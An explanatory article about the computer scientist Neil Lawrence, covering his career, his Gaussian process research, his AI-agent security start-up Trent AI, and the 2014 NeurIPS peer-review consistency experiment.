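# Neil Lawrence: career, research and public views

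## What posts has Neil Lawrence held, and how did he reach them?

Neil Lawrence is a British computer scientist who works on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Since October 2019 he has been the first DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning at the University of Cambridge. He was previously an academic in Sheffield and Manchester for about fifteen years, then a director of machine learning at Amazon for three. Researchers know him mainly for his work on Gaussian processes, a statistical method explained below. General readers are more likely to know him for *The Atomic Human*, his book on how human intelligence differs from machine intelligence.

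British institutions often ask Lawrence what to make of AI. In September 2026, after a run of doomsday headlines, the Health Foundation, a charity, had him as the guest on its podcast episode *Should we worry about AI in health care?* (2026). Government bodies have also put him on their panels. Institutions turn to him partly because, unlike most professors, he has both done the mathematics and had to make it work inside a very large company.

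The dates of his early posts come from Lawrence's own biography on his website, which he last updated in September 2026. He gave the same dates for a 2017 TEDxExeter talk, *Living together*.

| Dates | Post or qualification |
|---|---|
| 1994 | Degree in mechanical engineering, University of Southampton |
| After 1994 | Field engineer on oil rigs, Schlumberger |
| 2000 | PhD, University of Cambridge |
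| About 2000–2001 | Researcher, Microsoft Research, Cambridge |
| About 2001–2006 | Lecturer, then (from 2005) senior lecturer, University of Sheffield |
| January 2007–August 2010 | Senior research fellow, University of Manchester |
| August 2010–2019 | Professor, University of Sheffield (on leave while at Amazon; visiting professor since) |
| 2016–2019 | Director of Machine Learning, Amazon, Cambridge |
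| October 2019– | DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning, University of Cambridge |
| October 2019, for five years | Senior Turing AI Fellow |
| 2025– | Co-founder and chief scientist, Trent AI |

### From oil rigs to a doctorate

Lawrence meant to be an engineer. In *Neil Lawrence* (2021), a memoir for the magazine of his Cambridge college, St John's, he recalls that a psychometric test at school recommended about fifteen types of engineering. As a student at Southampton, he spent a summer designing turbocharger bearings for the manufacturer AlliedSignal, and his final-year project was on the vibrations that made early turbodiesel engines so noisy.

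His first job was as a wireline logging engineer with Schlumberger, the oilfield services company, lowering instruments down wells on a cable to measure the properties of the rock. He had hoped to work in Colombia or Nigeria but was sent to Morecambe and Great Yarmouth. The pay was high and the work was dangerous, since field engineers handle radioactive tools and explosives. When he wasn't needed on the drill floor, he began coding neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units whose connections adjust until the output fits the data.

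In August 1997 he went to a two-week summer school on machine learning at the Newton Institute, a mathematics research centre in Cambridge. In his lecture *AutoAI*, he recalls seeing his first tutorial on Gaussian processes there. Chris Williams gave it, and Christopher Bishop, Lawrence's doctoral supervisor, had organised the programme. Lawrence gave up his oil-industry salary for a PhD at the Cambridge Computer Laboratory, where he was the first student to work on machine learning. He finished in 2000 with a thesis on variational inference.

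Gaussian processes and variational inference both come up again and again in his later work, and a garden thermometer is enough to explain them.

If a thermometer is read at nine and eleven in the morning, the two readings don't determine the temperature at ten. But temperatures at nearby hours tend to be alike, so the temperature at ten is probably close to both readings, while the temperature at midnight is much less certain. A Gaussian process expresses this reasoning as a probability distribution over functions, which here are all the curves the day's temperature might trace. Under this distribution, the temperatures at any finite set of hours follow a joint Gaussian distribution (the bell curve, extended to many quantities at once). The person building the model supplies a rule, called the kernel or covariance function, for how strongly the temperatures at two different hours vary together.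 In this example, they vary together strongly if the hours are close and weakly if they are far apart.

In *AutoAI*, Lawrence explains the next step by describing a machine that draws one possible temperature curve after another and discards every curve that misses either reading by more than the thermometer's error would allow. The remaining curves run close together at nine and eleven, spread a little at ten, and fan out widely by midnight. Their average at ten o'clock is the prediction, and their spread shows how far to trust it. Nobody would do this literally, because nearly all the curves would miss and the machine would take ages to produce a handful that fit. But if the thermometer's errors also follow a bell curve, the mathematics of the Gaussian process gives exactly the same answer without drawing any curves.

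That convenience disappears under less favourable assumptions. Suppose that any of twenty-four hourly readings might be worthless because the sun was on the thermometer. The readings then have more than sixteen million possible combinations of good and bad, and each extra reading doubles the number of combinations. Each combination implies its own set of plausible curves, and the exact answer is a weighted blend of them all. Variational inference replaces a distribution like this, which cannot be computed, with the closest one from a simpler family. One might allow only a single bell curve for each hour, then shift the centres and widths until the match with the true distribution stops improving. The distance to the true distribution cannot be computed in full, but under a suitable measure the missing part is the same for every candidate. It therefore drops out when candidates are compared,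 and a computer can efficiently improve the match step by step.

The method can understate uncertainty. If the readings are compatible with two quite different temperatures at noon, a single bell curve may cover only one of them.

### Sheffield and Manchester

Lawrence wanted to take what he had learned into industry, but around 2000 few companies were interested. He spent a year at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, then took a lectureship at Sheffield, which promoted him to senior lecturer in 2005. In January 2007 he moved to the School of Computer Science at Manchester as a senior research fellow in its machine learning and optimisation group. He returned to Sheffield as a professor in August 2010, in what he calls a collaborative chair in neuroscience and computer science. *Professor Neil Lawrence*, from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, gives his title as Professor in Computational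 Biology and Machine Learning and describes the post as joint between the two departments.

The joint post suited his research because his Sheffield group built probabilistic models for computational biology and personalised health, where data are scarce and noisy and a prediction is of little use without some idea of how wrong it might be. His best-known methods, the Gaussian process latent variable model and the deep Gaussian process, date from his years at Sheffield and Manchester. So does GPy, free software the group started so that people could use Gaussian processes without working through the mathematics each time.

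In the memoir, Lawrence writes that research funding for machine learning was hard to get, and that by 2015 the team he had built was starting to break up. The field was booming that year, but the boom was largely in neural networks, and a good deal of it was inside companies.

### Amazon, 2016 to 2019

Lawrence left after Amazon bought Inferentia, a small company he had founded with Eric Bridgstock. Bridgstock was an engineer who specialised in plastic pipe joints, and Lawrence compares him to Brunel. This account is Lawrence's own, and he gives neither a price nor a date for the sale. When Amazon asked where he would like to work, he pushed for an office in Cambridge. He had lived there before, and the city had many good machine learning people, including the researcher Zoubin Ghahramani.

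He became Director of Machine Learning at Amazon in 2016, and by 2017 he was leading Amazon Research Cambridge while on leave from his Sheffield chair. He worked on deploying machine learning in Amazon's supply chain, its voice assistant Alexa and Prime Air, its drone delivery project.

He writes that much of the job was managing expectations. Amazon was well placed to profit from advances in AI, but a method that works in an academic setting is still far from working in a real warehouse or on the road. He found that even people at large technology companies could be overawed by machine learning and treat AI as a panacea. They also tended to underestimate the effort that good data requires. He has tried to address this problem with Data Readiness Levels, a proposed common vocabulary for describing the state of a dataset. He published these remarks in spring 2021, before chatbots had reached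 the general public, so they concern the AI of that time, such as forecasting systems, robot arms and driverless vehicles.

The technical lessons he took from Amazon are clearer in *AutoAI*, which uses an automated buying system as its example. One component predicts how much of a product customers will want, another predicts how much suppliers can deliver, and a third decides what to order, given storage costs. In a large company, a separate team usually owns each component and is responsible only for that component. Amazon's original website software, Obidos, was a single body of code, which the company phased out in 2006 in favour of this modular arrangement. Modules are easier to build and scale, but Lawrence argues that nobody is then responsible for the whole system, and that a change to one component can have effects several steps away that no team foresees.

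### The DeepMind chair

Cambridge announced his appointment on 18 September 2019, after an international search. Collins (2019) reported that a gift from DeepMind, the London AI company that Google owns, supported the new chair, but did not give the amount. DeepMind was also supporting four master's students from underrepresented groups. Lawrence works for the university, not for DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, said he had gained much from Cambridge's Department of Computer Science and Technology, and praised Lawrence's work in computational biology and his advocacy for technology in the developing world. Lawrence started on 1 October, according to his website, and kept a visiting post at Sheffield.

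He has given more than one reason for returning to a university. When the move was announced, he cited Cambridge's expertise "in all aspects of systems and data" and a desperate shortage of the machine learning specialists needed to fulfil the promise of AI. In the 2021 memoir he called it his dream job and added that the opportunities to influence are "far greater" in academia than in industry. Professors constantly influence people through teaching, and by then he was spending much of his time on executive education, AI policy and data governance. His claim is disputable in general, given how many people use what Amazon makes, but easier to accept for someone who wanted to affect public policy, since a government is likely to be warier of taking advice on regulating technology companies from a director of one.

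The third reason relates to Africa, where Lawrence had been working since about 2014 with Data Science Africa. The group describes itself as a bottom-up initiative and runs a yearly workshop and summer school with partners such as Makerere University in Uganda. By 2019, as he reports in *Real World Machine Learning Challenges*, it had held events in Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania, Nigeria, Ethiopia and Ghana. Its central idea is "end-to-end" data science, in which a project might begin with data collection in a farmer's field and end with a decision at the Ministry of Agriculture, or begin with counts of malaria cases at health centres and end with the distribution of medicine.

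A British researcher more often receives one piece of such a problem, with the data already collected and someone else responsible for acting on the result. When Cambridge announced his appointment, Lawrence said that people in the UK or Europe rarely ask for work on the whole problem, that such work is possible in Africa, and that "it leads to better solutions". He said he wanted to approach machine learning at Cambridge in this way. The idea fits his experience at Amazon, where the difficulty also lay in connecting the parts.

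### The Turing fellowship

Three weeks into the new job, Lawrence had funding for this. On 24 October 2019, in *Government backs next generation of scientists to transform healthcare*, the British government named him one of the first five Turing AI Fellows, who shared £8.5 million. He was the only Senior Fellow among them. His project was to cover the whole process of building an AI system, from acquiring data to making decisions, including ways to monitor a running system for performance, interpretability and fairness.

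He calls the programme AutoAI, by contrast with AutoML, the existing practice of automating the training of a single model. His argument for it starts from "intellectual debt", the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain's term for what builds up when people rely on systems that work but that they cannot explain. Zittrain traces the debt to individual models that are hard to interpret. Lawrence partly disagrees, saying that statisticians have good tools for examining one model, provided they know what decision it serves. For instance, they can change an input and see whether the output changes, or check the model's accuracy on a separate set of cases. He argues that the lasting trouble comes from many components interacting after everyone has forgotten what each was for. A bank could end up not understanding its own automated loan system, even though it is expected under European data protection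 law to explain such decisions to its customers.

His proposed remedy, which draws on the statistics of his early career, is to use emulators. An emulator is a statistical model trained to approximate another piece of software, such as a weather simulation or one component of the buying system, and to estimate its own uncertainty. Engineers can use its quick answer when the uncertainty is low and run the original software otherwise. Gaussian processes suit this job because their predictions include a measure of uncertainty. Lawrence wanted networks of emulators that would assemble automatically on demand to answer questions about a whole system, such as how a change in one forecast would affect the final orders. He described that goal as "highly ambitious" and planned the work so that the intermediate steps would be useful in their own right. ML@CL, his research group at Cambridge, lists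 more than a dozen publications under the programme, including a survey of case studies on what goes wrong when organisations deploy machine learning and a paper on data sharing in Africa during the Covid-19 pandemic.

Lawrence's fellowship has probably ended. According to the University of Oxford's *Yarin Gal announced as Turing AI Fellow*, the first five appointments were for five years, so his would have ended in late 2024. The government's *Turing Artificial Intelligence Fellowships*, updated in February 2025, still includes him, but it covers everyone the scheme has supported. The medium and long biographies on Lawrence's site still describe the fellowship in the present tense, but they are probably out of date, as the two short ones leave it out.

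### University and government roles

At Cambridge, Lawrence leads ai@cam, which the university calls its flagship mission on AI, and the Accelerate Programme for Scientific Discovery, which helps researchers in other sciences use machine learning. He is also a professorial fellow of Queens' College, Cambridge.

His work for government grew during the pandemic. In 2020 he helped convene DELVE, a group that the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, set up so that researchers from many disciplines could contribute to the Covid-19 response. He has written that the Accelerate Programme and a separate project on data trusts continued DELVE's collaborative spirit.

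He lists his other advisory posts without dates, but separates past from present. He used to be a member of the AI Council, which advised the British government, and interim chair of the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body. He has also been an independent adviser to the Competition and Markets Authority, which regulates monopolies and mergers. As of September 2026 he was a commissioner on the national AI commission of the MHRA, Britain's regulator of medicines and medical devices, and chaired its technology working group. He also sat on the responsible AI panel of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, lists him as a member of the international committee that advises on its part in Canada's AI strategy.

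### Trent AI

In 2025, while keeping his university post, Lawrence founded Trent AI, a London security company, with Eno Thereska and Zhenwen Dai. Thereska is chief executive, Dai is chief technology officer and Lawrence is chief scientist. All three had worked at Amazon. On 7 April 2026 the company announced 13 million dollars of seed funding, usually a start-up's first substantial round. The venture capital firms LocalGlobe and Cambridge Innovation Capital led the round, according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI and Spotify leaders back London-based AI agent security startup* (2026). Executives from OpenAI, Spotify, Databricks and Amazon Web Services also invested as individuals.

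The company sells protection for AI agents, programs that use other software to carry out tasks on their own. An agent with access to a company's database and email can do a lot of damage if an attacker takes control of it, or if somebody gave it more access than its task required. SiliconANGLE's *AI agent security startup Trent AI launches with $13M in funding* (2026) describes a product made up of four groups of agents. The first looks for weaknesses in a customer's agents, the outside tools they use and the machines they run on, and simulates how an attacker might chain several small flaws together. The second ranks these weaknesses, so that a hole in a financial application comes above one in a test system with no sensitive data. The third proposes repairs, which developers can apply with a few clicks, and the fourth tracks how the customer's security changes over time.

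At its launch, Trent AI claimed that its security product was the first of its kind and found threats better than tools designed for conventional software. The early customers' praise in the press coverage also came through the company. The link with Lawrence's research is clearer, since he had argued since 2019 that somebody should monitor the whole system after it goes live, and Trent AI sells that service. The company also gives him a commercial interest in how seriously organisations take the risks of AI agents while he sits on a government panel on responsible AI. He names the company in most of the biographies on his website.

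## What did his research add to machine learning?

Researchers normally use a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, to predict an output from a known input, such as the temperature from the time of day. Lawrence's best-known work began with a case where nobody has recorded the inputs.

### The Gaussian process latent variable model

Suppose engineers take twelve readings of the oil, water and gas in a pipeline, and do this a thousand times. Each set of readings is a point in twelve-dimensional space, which nobody can picture. A two-dimensional map that placed similar flows close together would show whether the readings fall into groups. The usual tool is principal component analysis (PCA), which projects the points onto the plane along which they vary most. But if the data lie on a curved surface, this projection can make separate groups overlap.

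In 1999 Michael Tipping and Christopher Bishop, Lawrence's doctoral supervisor, recast PCA as a probability model. Each data point y has an unseen position x on the map, called its latent variable. A matrix of weights W turns that position into readings: y = Wx + noise. Averaging over both the positions and the weights is intractable, so they averaged over every possible position and looked for the single best W.

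Lawrence (2003) turned this round in a NeurIPS paper, averaging over the mapping W and looking for the best positions. He gave the full account two years later, and Lawrence (2005), in *Probabilistic Non-linear Principal Component Analysis with Gaussian Process Latent Variable Models*, proved that the two routes lead to the same answer when the mapping is linear. After the averaging, each of the twelve measurements, taken across all the data points, follows a joint Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance

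K = XXᵀ + β⁻¹I

Here X is a table with one row for each of the N data points, giving that point's coordinates on the map, and Xᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. I is the N × N identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and β⁻¹ is the variance of the noise. The best map is the X that maximises the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability density that the model gives to the data:

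L = −(DN/2) ln 2π − (D/2) ln |K| − ½ tr(K⁻¹YYᵀ)

Y is the N × D table of data, with D measurements for each point (twelve for the pipeline). ln is the natural logarithm, |K| is the determinant of K, K⁻¹ is its inverse, and tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Each entry of YYᵀ measures how similar two data points are, and the matching entry of K measures how similar they are by their positions on the map. The last term therefore favours maps on which the similarities match those in the data. The determinant term stops K from growing without limit, which would let it fit any data.

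This K is also the covariance of a Gaussian process with a linear kernel, in which the similarity of two points is the product of their coordinates, added up. Nothing in L requires the kernel to be linear. Lawrence could replace it with a curved one, such as

k(x, x′) = θ exp(−(γ/2)‖x − x′‖²)

plus terms for noise and a constant offset. Here ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two points on the map, θ sets the overall scale, and γ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The mapping from the map to the data can now bend, and the result is the Gaussian process latent variable model, or GP-LVM.

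PCA can be solved directly with linear algebra, but the GP-LVM has to start from a rough map and improve it in small steps, and it can get stuck on a poor one. Lawrence showed this with the "Swiss roll", a flat sheet curled into a spiral in three dimensions. The GP-LVM failed to unroll the sheet when he started it from the PCA map, but succeeded when he started it from the output of Isomap, another method already known to solve the problem.

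His main example was the pipeline. The twelve readings came from three kinds of flow: stratified, annular (in rings) and homogeneous. To score a map, he assigned each point to the class of its nearest neighbour on the map and counted the mistakes. He compared several methods, including GTM, an earlier non-linear method by Bishop, Markus Svensén and Chris Williams.

| Method | Errors, 100 points | Errors, 1,000 points |
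|---|---|---|
| PCA | 20 | 162 |
| GTM | 7 | 11 |
| Full GP-LVM | 4 | 1 |
| Sparse GP-LVM, same kernel | not tested | 24 |

The improvement over PCA is far too large to be luck. The gap between 4 and 7 errors is less convincing, although Lawrence favoured GTM by reporting its best result from a range of settings. The data were artificial, so he knew in advance that a low-dimensional description existed. He also ran each of the main experiments only once, including the one with 1,000 points.

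The GP-LVM can fill in missing measurements because it is a probability model that runs from the map to the data. A score for maps doesn't capture this practical advantage. Lawrence removed a fifth of the pixels from 400 test images of handwritten 2s. A version of the model designed for black-and-white pixels got 23.5% of the missing pixels wrong, compared with 51.5% for assuming they were all blank.

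### Making the method affordable

The full GP-LVM is slow because its search takes many steps, and each step inverts the N × N matrix K. Each inversion takes on the order of N³ operations, or about a billion for 1,000 points.

The sparse version in the table chooses an active set of the d points that most reduce the model's uncertainty and fits the kernel to them alone. It then places each remaining point on the map separately. Choosing the active set takes the most computation, about d²N operations. With d = 100 and N = 1,000, that is ten million operations, a hundredth of the number needed for one full step.

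In 2005, Lawrence's full method was excellent for small datasets, but the faster sparse version was less accurate, making 24 errors instead of 1. On 3,000 handwritten digits, for which the full method was impractical, the sparse version made 208 errors. PCA made 780, and GTM, his supervisor's method, made 158.

The GP-LVM also estimated a single best position for each point. If the user allowed too many dimensions, it could overfit, fitting noise as if it were structure. Titsias and Lawrence (2010), in *Bayesian Gaussian Process Latent Variable Model*, averaged over the positions as well as the mapping. The exact average can't be calculated because the positions appear inside the inverse of K, so they used variational inference, which substitutes the closest distribution from a simpler family. Each point's position became a Gaussian distribution with an adjustable centre and width. They also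 added inducing variables, the function's values at a small number of extra inputs, which stand in for the whole function and make the remaining calculations possible.

The calculation yields a lower bound on the marginal likelihood, which is the probability density of the data after averaging over the unknown positions and functions. Fitting the model means raising this bound. The kernel has a separate weight for each dimension of the map, and fitting drives the weights of unnecessary dimensions towards zero, so the user doesn't have to guess how many dimensions to use.

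Titsias and Lawrence started with ten dimensions for the 1,000 oil-flow points, and their method switched off seven. A map of the two strongest dimensions gave 3 errors, compared with 26 for a standard sparse GP-LVM. They also hid half the pixels in pictures of a face and used the method to reconstruct them. The average error was 7.4, compared with 9.7 for the standard version with five dimensions and 19.7 with ten.

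In 2013, Gaussian processes were still hard to use on large datasets. Hensman, Fusi and Lawrence wrote in *Gaussian Processes for Big Data* (2013) that "large" traditionally meant more than a few thousand points. Existing methods with m inducing variables reduced the computation from order n³ to order nm², where n is the number of data points, but each step still had to go through all the data. Hensman and colleagues kept an explicit probability distribution over the inducing variables instead of eliminating them from the equations. This makes the bound used to train the model a sum with one term for each data point, plus a term that doesn't depend on the data. An algorithm can estimate that sum from a small random batch, take a step, and repeat with another batch. Each step takes on the order of m³ operations, however many data points there are.

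They used the method to predict US flight delays from eight variables, such as aircraft age and departure time. They trained it on 700,000 flights, with 1,000 inducing variables. By the formulas above, an exact method would have needed roughly 340 million times as many operations per step. They could have used more of the nearly two million flights available, but didn't want to overload a shared computer just before a submission deadline.

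The predictions were better than those of ordinary Gaussian processes fitted to subsets of 800 to 1,200 flights. On 75,000 apartment sales in England and Wales, the mean squared error in the logarithm of the price was 0.426, against 0.502 for an ordinary Gaussian process fitted to 1,200 sales. These are weak comparisons, because the ordinary Gaussian processes were fitted to only a tiny part of the data. The experiments show that the method makes good use of more data, but not that it beats other kinds of model. Its lasting importance probably comes from later work on deep Gaussian processes, which relied on it. Lawrence returned to the idea nine years later in *Generalised GPLVM with Stochastic Variational Inference* (Lalchand, Ravuri and Lawrence, 2022), which adapted the Bayesian GP-LVM to training in small batches.

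### Deep Gaussian processes

Most common kernels assume that a function is equally smooth everywhere. This assumption is poor for a garden thermometer, whose reading barely changes all night and then jumps whenever the sun comes out. One solution is to apply two functions in sequence. The first stretches the daylight hours and squeezes the night, and the second maps this distorted timeline to temperature, which now changes at a more even pace. The combined function is f(x) = f₂(f₁(x)).

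A deep Gaussian process is a chain of functions, each modelled by a Gaussian process, in which the output of one is the input of the next. The chain as a whole is not a Gaussian process. It can represent much more complicated behaviour than a single Gaussian process, but the exact formulas that make Gaussian processes convenient no longer apply.

In 2007, Lawrence and A. J. Moore stacked Gaussian processes, using single best values for the hidden layers. The user had to specify the structure beforehand, and the method gave no score for comparing structures. In *Deep Gaussian Processes* (2013), Lawrence and his doctoral student Andreas Damianou extended the 2010 variational bound to any number of layers. The bound estimates how well a model accounts for the data after averaging over the hidden layers. It therefore penalises needless complexity, and researchers can use it to choose the number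 of layers.

Neural networks with many layers were having great success, but they needed a lot of data, and it was unclear whether depth helped without it. Damianou and Lawrence fitted models with one to five layers to just 150 images of handwritten digits, fifty each of 0, 1 and 6. The bound rose with each added layer, and nearest-neighbour errors fell from 5 with one layer to 1 with five. When they generated images from the model, the lower layers controlled local details, such as whether the circle of a 0 was closed, and the top layer varied the whole shape.

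This is suggestive but weak evidence that depth helps with little data. A difference of four errors in 150 is small, and the images came from only three easily distinguished classes. Using a lower bound to compare models is also a problem, because a model's bound can be higher either because the model explains the data better or because the bound is closer to the true value.

Salimbeni and Deisenroth (2017) made a more serious criticism in *Doubly Stochastic Variational Inference for Deep Gaussian Processes*. To keep the calculation tractable, the 2013 approximation treats the inputs to each layer as independent of the outputs of the layer before. In the true model they are the same quantities apart from some noise, and ignoring this link tends to make the model overconfident. When Salimbeni and Deisenroth tried the 2013 method, they found that layers tended to get "turned off", passing on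 almost nothing but noise, which defeats the purpose of stacking them.

They addressed this by keeping the links between layers and giving up on an exact formula for the bound. Their algorithm sends each data point up through the layers, drawing a random value at each layer, and uses the results to estimate the bound. It also works on small random batches of data, as Hensman and colleagues' method did. The method is called "doubly stochastic" because both the drawn values and the batches are random.

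The method worked much better in practice. On eight standard datasets, the deepest model did best on five and roughly matched a single-layer Gaussian process on the other three. The method also scaled to a billion New York taxi journeys, where using five layers cut the error in predicted journey times by 19% compared with a single layer with 500 inducing variables. For flight delays, the reduction was only 4%.

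Salimbeni and Deisenroth also compared their deep Gaussian processes with neural networks on two large physics problems, using a score that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfection. The results were effectively tied for detecting signs of supersymmetry, with 0.877 for deep Gaussian processes and 0.876 for a deep neural network. The neural network did clearly better at detecting the Higgs boson, scoring 0.885 against 0.846.

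The original paper won the 2023 AISTATS Test of Time Award, which goes to a paper from ten years earlier that has had a prominent impact. The conference had not listed it among its notable papers in 2013. Damianou (2023) conceded that its experiments were not necessarily groundbreaking and attributed its influence to a new way of thinking about deep learning. He gave much of the credit to the researchers who later built software for the models. That seems a fair account of what the award recognised, given how much repair the original method needed.

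### Where these models stand now

Engineers and physicists use deep Gaussian processes as emulators, also called surrogates, of simulations that need a lot of computing. Chang and Sung (2026), in *Efficient Deep Gaussian Process Surrogates via Mini-Batch Latent MAP Estimation*, tested several ways of fitting them on simulations of satellite drag, a high explosive and the Z Machine physics experiment. Accurate drag estimates help satellite operators predict orbits and avoid collisions.

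No fitting method was best on every problem. Chang and Sung's method looks for a single best set of hidden values instead of averaging over them, and they cite Lawrence's original GP-LVM as a precedent. On the satellite simulations, it had the lowest typical percentage error for all three atmospheric gases they tried. Each run took 30 to 40 minutes, compared with over 200 minutes for a more thorough method that samples the hidden values. More than a decade after Damianou and Lawrence's work, researchers still haven't settled how best to fit these models. One reason, according to *Adaptive Generalized Elliptical Slice Sampling* (2026), is that the hidden layers often have several quite different plausible settings, which many sampling methods handle badly.

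*Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026), a guide to choosing experiments automatically, describes a use of deep Gaussian processes to predict several properties of metal alloys from incomplete data. But it also warns of "unreliable learning with small datasets" and recommends ordinary Gaussian processes for many small problems. This weakens the original case for the deep version, whose main attraction in 2013 was learning from scarce data. The warning doesn't contradict the earlier claim, since a model may be able to learn from 150 images without doing so dependably on every small dataset.

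Comparisons with neural networks are mixed and depend on the type of Gaussian process. *Continuous-depth Deep Gaussian Processes* (2026) reports prediction errors on six datasets. A plain deep Gaussian process did almost exactly as well as a single-layer sparse one, so the extra layers helped very little. A neural ordinary differential equation, a type of neural network that transforms its input continuously, did better than the plain deep Gaussian process on four of the six datasets. FlowDGP, a newer kind of deep Gaussian process, had a lower average error than that network on five.

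Ordinary Gaussian processes still perform well where exact calculation is feasible. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) found a Gaussian process significantly more accurate than every neural network method tested on a turbulence modelling problem. The best of those methods was a deep ensemble, a group of separately trained networks whose disagreement indicates uncertainty. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), deep ensembles come close to Gaussian processes in estimating how reliable their predictions are, but the computation needed for training rises in proportion to the number of networks.

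Gaussian processes are useful where each data point is expensive and a user needs to know how far to trust a prediction. Damianou gives wind-tunnel tests and laboratory experiments as examples. Even with this research, Gaussian processes do not rival the neural networks behind today's language models, which learn from vast amounts of text.

### From models to systems

Lawrence's later research is less mathematical and concerns the problems organisations face when they try to use a model, beginning with the data. In his 2017 paper on Data Readiness Levels, he sorts datasets into three bands. Band C concerns access. Its lowest level is for "hearsay" data, which somebody says exist but nobody on the project has seen. Data reach band B once an analyst can load them. This band concerns whether the data faithfully record what they are supposed to, with the right units and with missing values properly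 marked. Band A concerns whether the data suit a particular question.

A hospital's appointment records might be complete and accurate, and so pass band B, but still be useless for estimating how many people are ill, because they leave out everyone who never made an appointment. The scheme provides terms for describing data but no way to measure it, so two analysts could grade the same dataset differently. In practice, it lets a manager ask what band the data are in before promising a date for the finished system.

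With Andrei Paleyes and Raoul-Gabriel Urma, Lawrence then surveyed published case studies of machine learning in use. They found that practitioners had trouble at every stage, from collecting data to training, checking, running and updating a model. Ethics, security and users' trust caused difficulties throughout. Such a survey can show the range of problems but not how common each is, because organisations choose which failures to publish.

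AutoAI's networks of emulators connect this concern to his earlier mathematics. If a Gaussian process emulates each component, and one component's output is the next one's input, the chain of emulators is a deep Gaussian process. An emulator that ignores how its inputs depend on the previous component can therefore make the whole system look more predictable than it is, which is the same problem that Salimbeni and Deisenroth found in the 2013 method.

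## What did his 2014 experiment on peer review find?

Lawrence was the founding editor of the Proceedings of Machine Learning Research, a free online series that publishes papers from many machine learning conferences. He has also chaired AISTATS, the conference that gave the deep Gaussian process paper its award. In 2014 he and Corinna Cortes of Google were the program chairs of NeurIPS, responsible for reviewing and final decisions on papers. He was its general chair the following year.

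In computer science, a conference paper is usually the final publication, not a step towards a journal article. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) note in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that researchers often rate conferences at least as highly as journals. Eric Price, a theoretical computer scientist who attended NeurIPS in 2014, wrote afterwards that getting papers into top conferences is "hugely important for our careers". Conferences rejected one of his papers three times before SODA, a theory conference, accepted it and named it the best student paper.

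Many researchers have a story like this and suspect that luck plays a large part in peer review. Cortes and Lawrence used their year in charge to measure how much luck matters.

### Two committees

NeurIPS received 1,678 submissions in 2014. Cortes and Lawrence picked 170 at random for two independent reviews and divided the program committee in half. The committee had 1,474 reviewers and 92 area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee the reviews and recommend decisions. They assigned reviewers to the two halves at random, with some selection by hand so that both had experts in every area. Four papers dropped out before the end, leaving 166. In fairness to the authors, the conference accepted any paper that either committee accepted.

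Lawrence sets out the result in his notes, *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment*.

| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Committee 2 accepted** | 22 | 22 |
| **Committee 2 rejected** | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers, or 25.9%. (Cortes and Lawrence's 2021 paper on the experiment mistakenly gives 25.0%.) An author about to submit might find this tolerable, since the committees agreed on about three papers in four.

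But most of that agreement was on rejections. Committee 1 accepted 43 papers, and Committee 2 rejected 21 of them. Committee 2 accepted 44, and Committee 1 rejected 22 of those. So about half the papers presented at the conference would have been rejected if the other committee had decided.

The two figures are linked by simple arithmetic. Suppose each committee accepts a share *a* of the papers and they disagree on a share *d*. Half of the disagreements are papers that Committee 1 accepted and Committee 2 rejected, so the chance that the other committee would reject an accepted paper is

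d / 2a

The acceptance rate, *a*, was 87 out of 332 decisions, or 26.2%, which means that 49% of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other. For the same amount of disagreement, this percentage is higher at more selective conferences. Rejections were much more consistent. When one committee rejected a paper, the other did too about 82% of the time.

Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers by lottery would disagree on 37.5% of them, and each would reject 75% of the papers the other accepted. By either measure, the real committees disagreed about a third less than that. Before reviewing began, Lawrence had forecast that they would disagree on 20% of papers and Cortes had forecast 25%, so the result was only slightly worse than the organisers expected.

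The "half" is a rough figure because it depends on so few accepted papers. Lawrence estimated that an independent committee would have kept between 38% and 64% of the programme. That range rules out a lottery, which would keep 25%, but leaves open whether most of the accepted papers would survive a second review. The experiment's design was also flawed because area chairs, unlike reviewers, knew which papers were duplicates. Lawrence could not rule out that the chairs had treated those papers a little more kindly. The committees accepted about 26% of the duplicates, compared with 23% of the other submissions, a gap small enough to be chance.

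### How outsiders read the result

Price thought the 26% figure misled people, and calculated that about 57% of accepted papers would fail a second review, with a margin of 40% to 75%. John Langford, who had helped run ICML, another leading machine learning conference, in 2012, put the figure at about 60% in *The NIPS experiment* and called it "arbitrariness". Both estimates are higher than Lawrence's because both men assumed that the committees had accepted about 22% of the papers, the conference's target, when they had actually accepted 26%. Putting 22.5% into the formula above gives almost exactly Price's answer. The table supports Lawrence's 49%, although that figure is also within Price's wide margin.

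Price also showed that two different models of how the conference treats individual papers fit the headline number equally well. In one, the conference reliably rejects the worse half of its submissions and tosses a coin for each of the rest, so even an outstanding paper has only a 50% chance. In the other, 7% of papers are certain to get in and all the others enter a lottery, so even the worst paper could be accepted.

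Langford concluded that the outcome was mostly arbitrary, which he hoped would comfort new authors whose papers had been rejected. He didn't think a conference should aim for zero arbitrariness, because a worthless selection rule can easily achieve it. For example, a conference could compute a digital fingerprint of each file and accept the papers whose fingerprints end in two zeros, and every rerun would pick the same papers.

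Boaz Barak was less troubled by the committees' disagreement. In *Quick comments on the NIPS experiment*, he argued that papers have different merits that appeal to different people, so there is no single correct list to find. He saw a committee's job as putting together a varied and stimulating programme, which different committees will naturally do differently. Perfect agreement would have worried him more, as a sign of groupthink.

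A comment under Barak's post supports his view. One of the program chairs, evidently Lawrence, wrote that they had gone through the papers on which the committees split, looking for fatal flaws that the rejecting committee had found and the accepting committee had missed. They found none. Broadly, the reviewers seemed to differ in opinion. This was an informal check by the people who ran the conference, but it counts against the idea that careless reviewing caused most of the splits.

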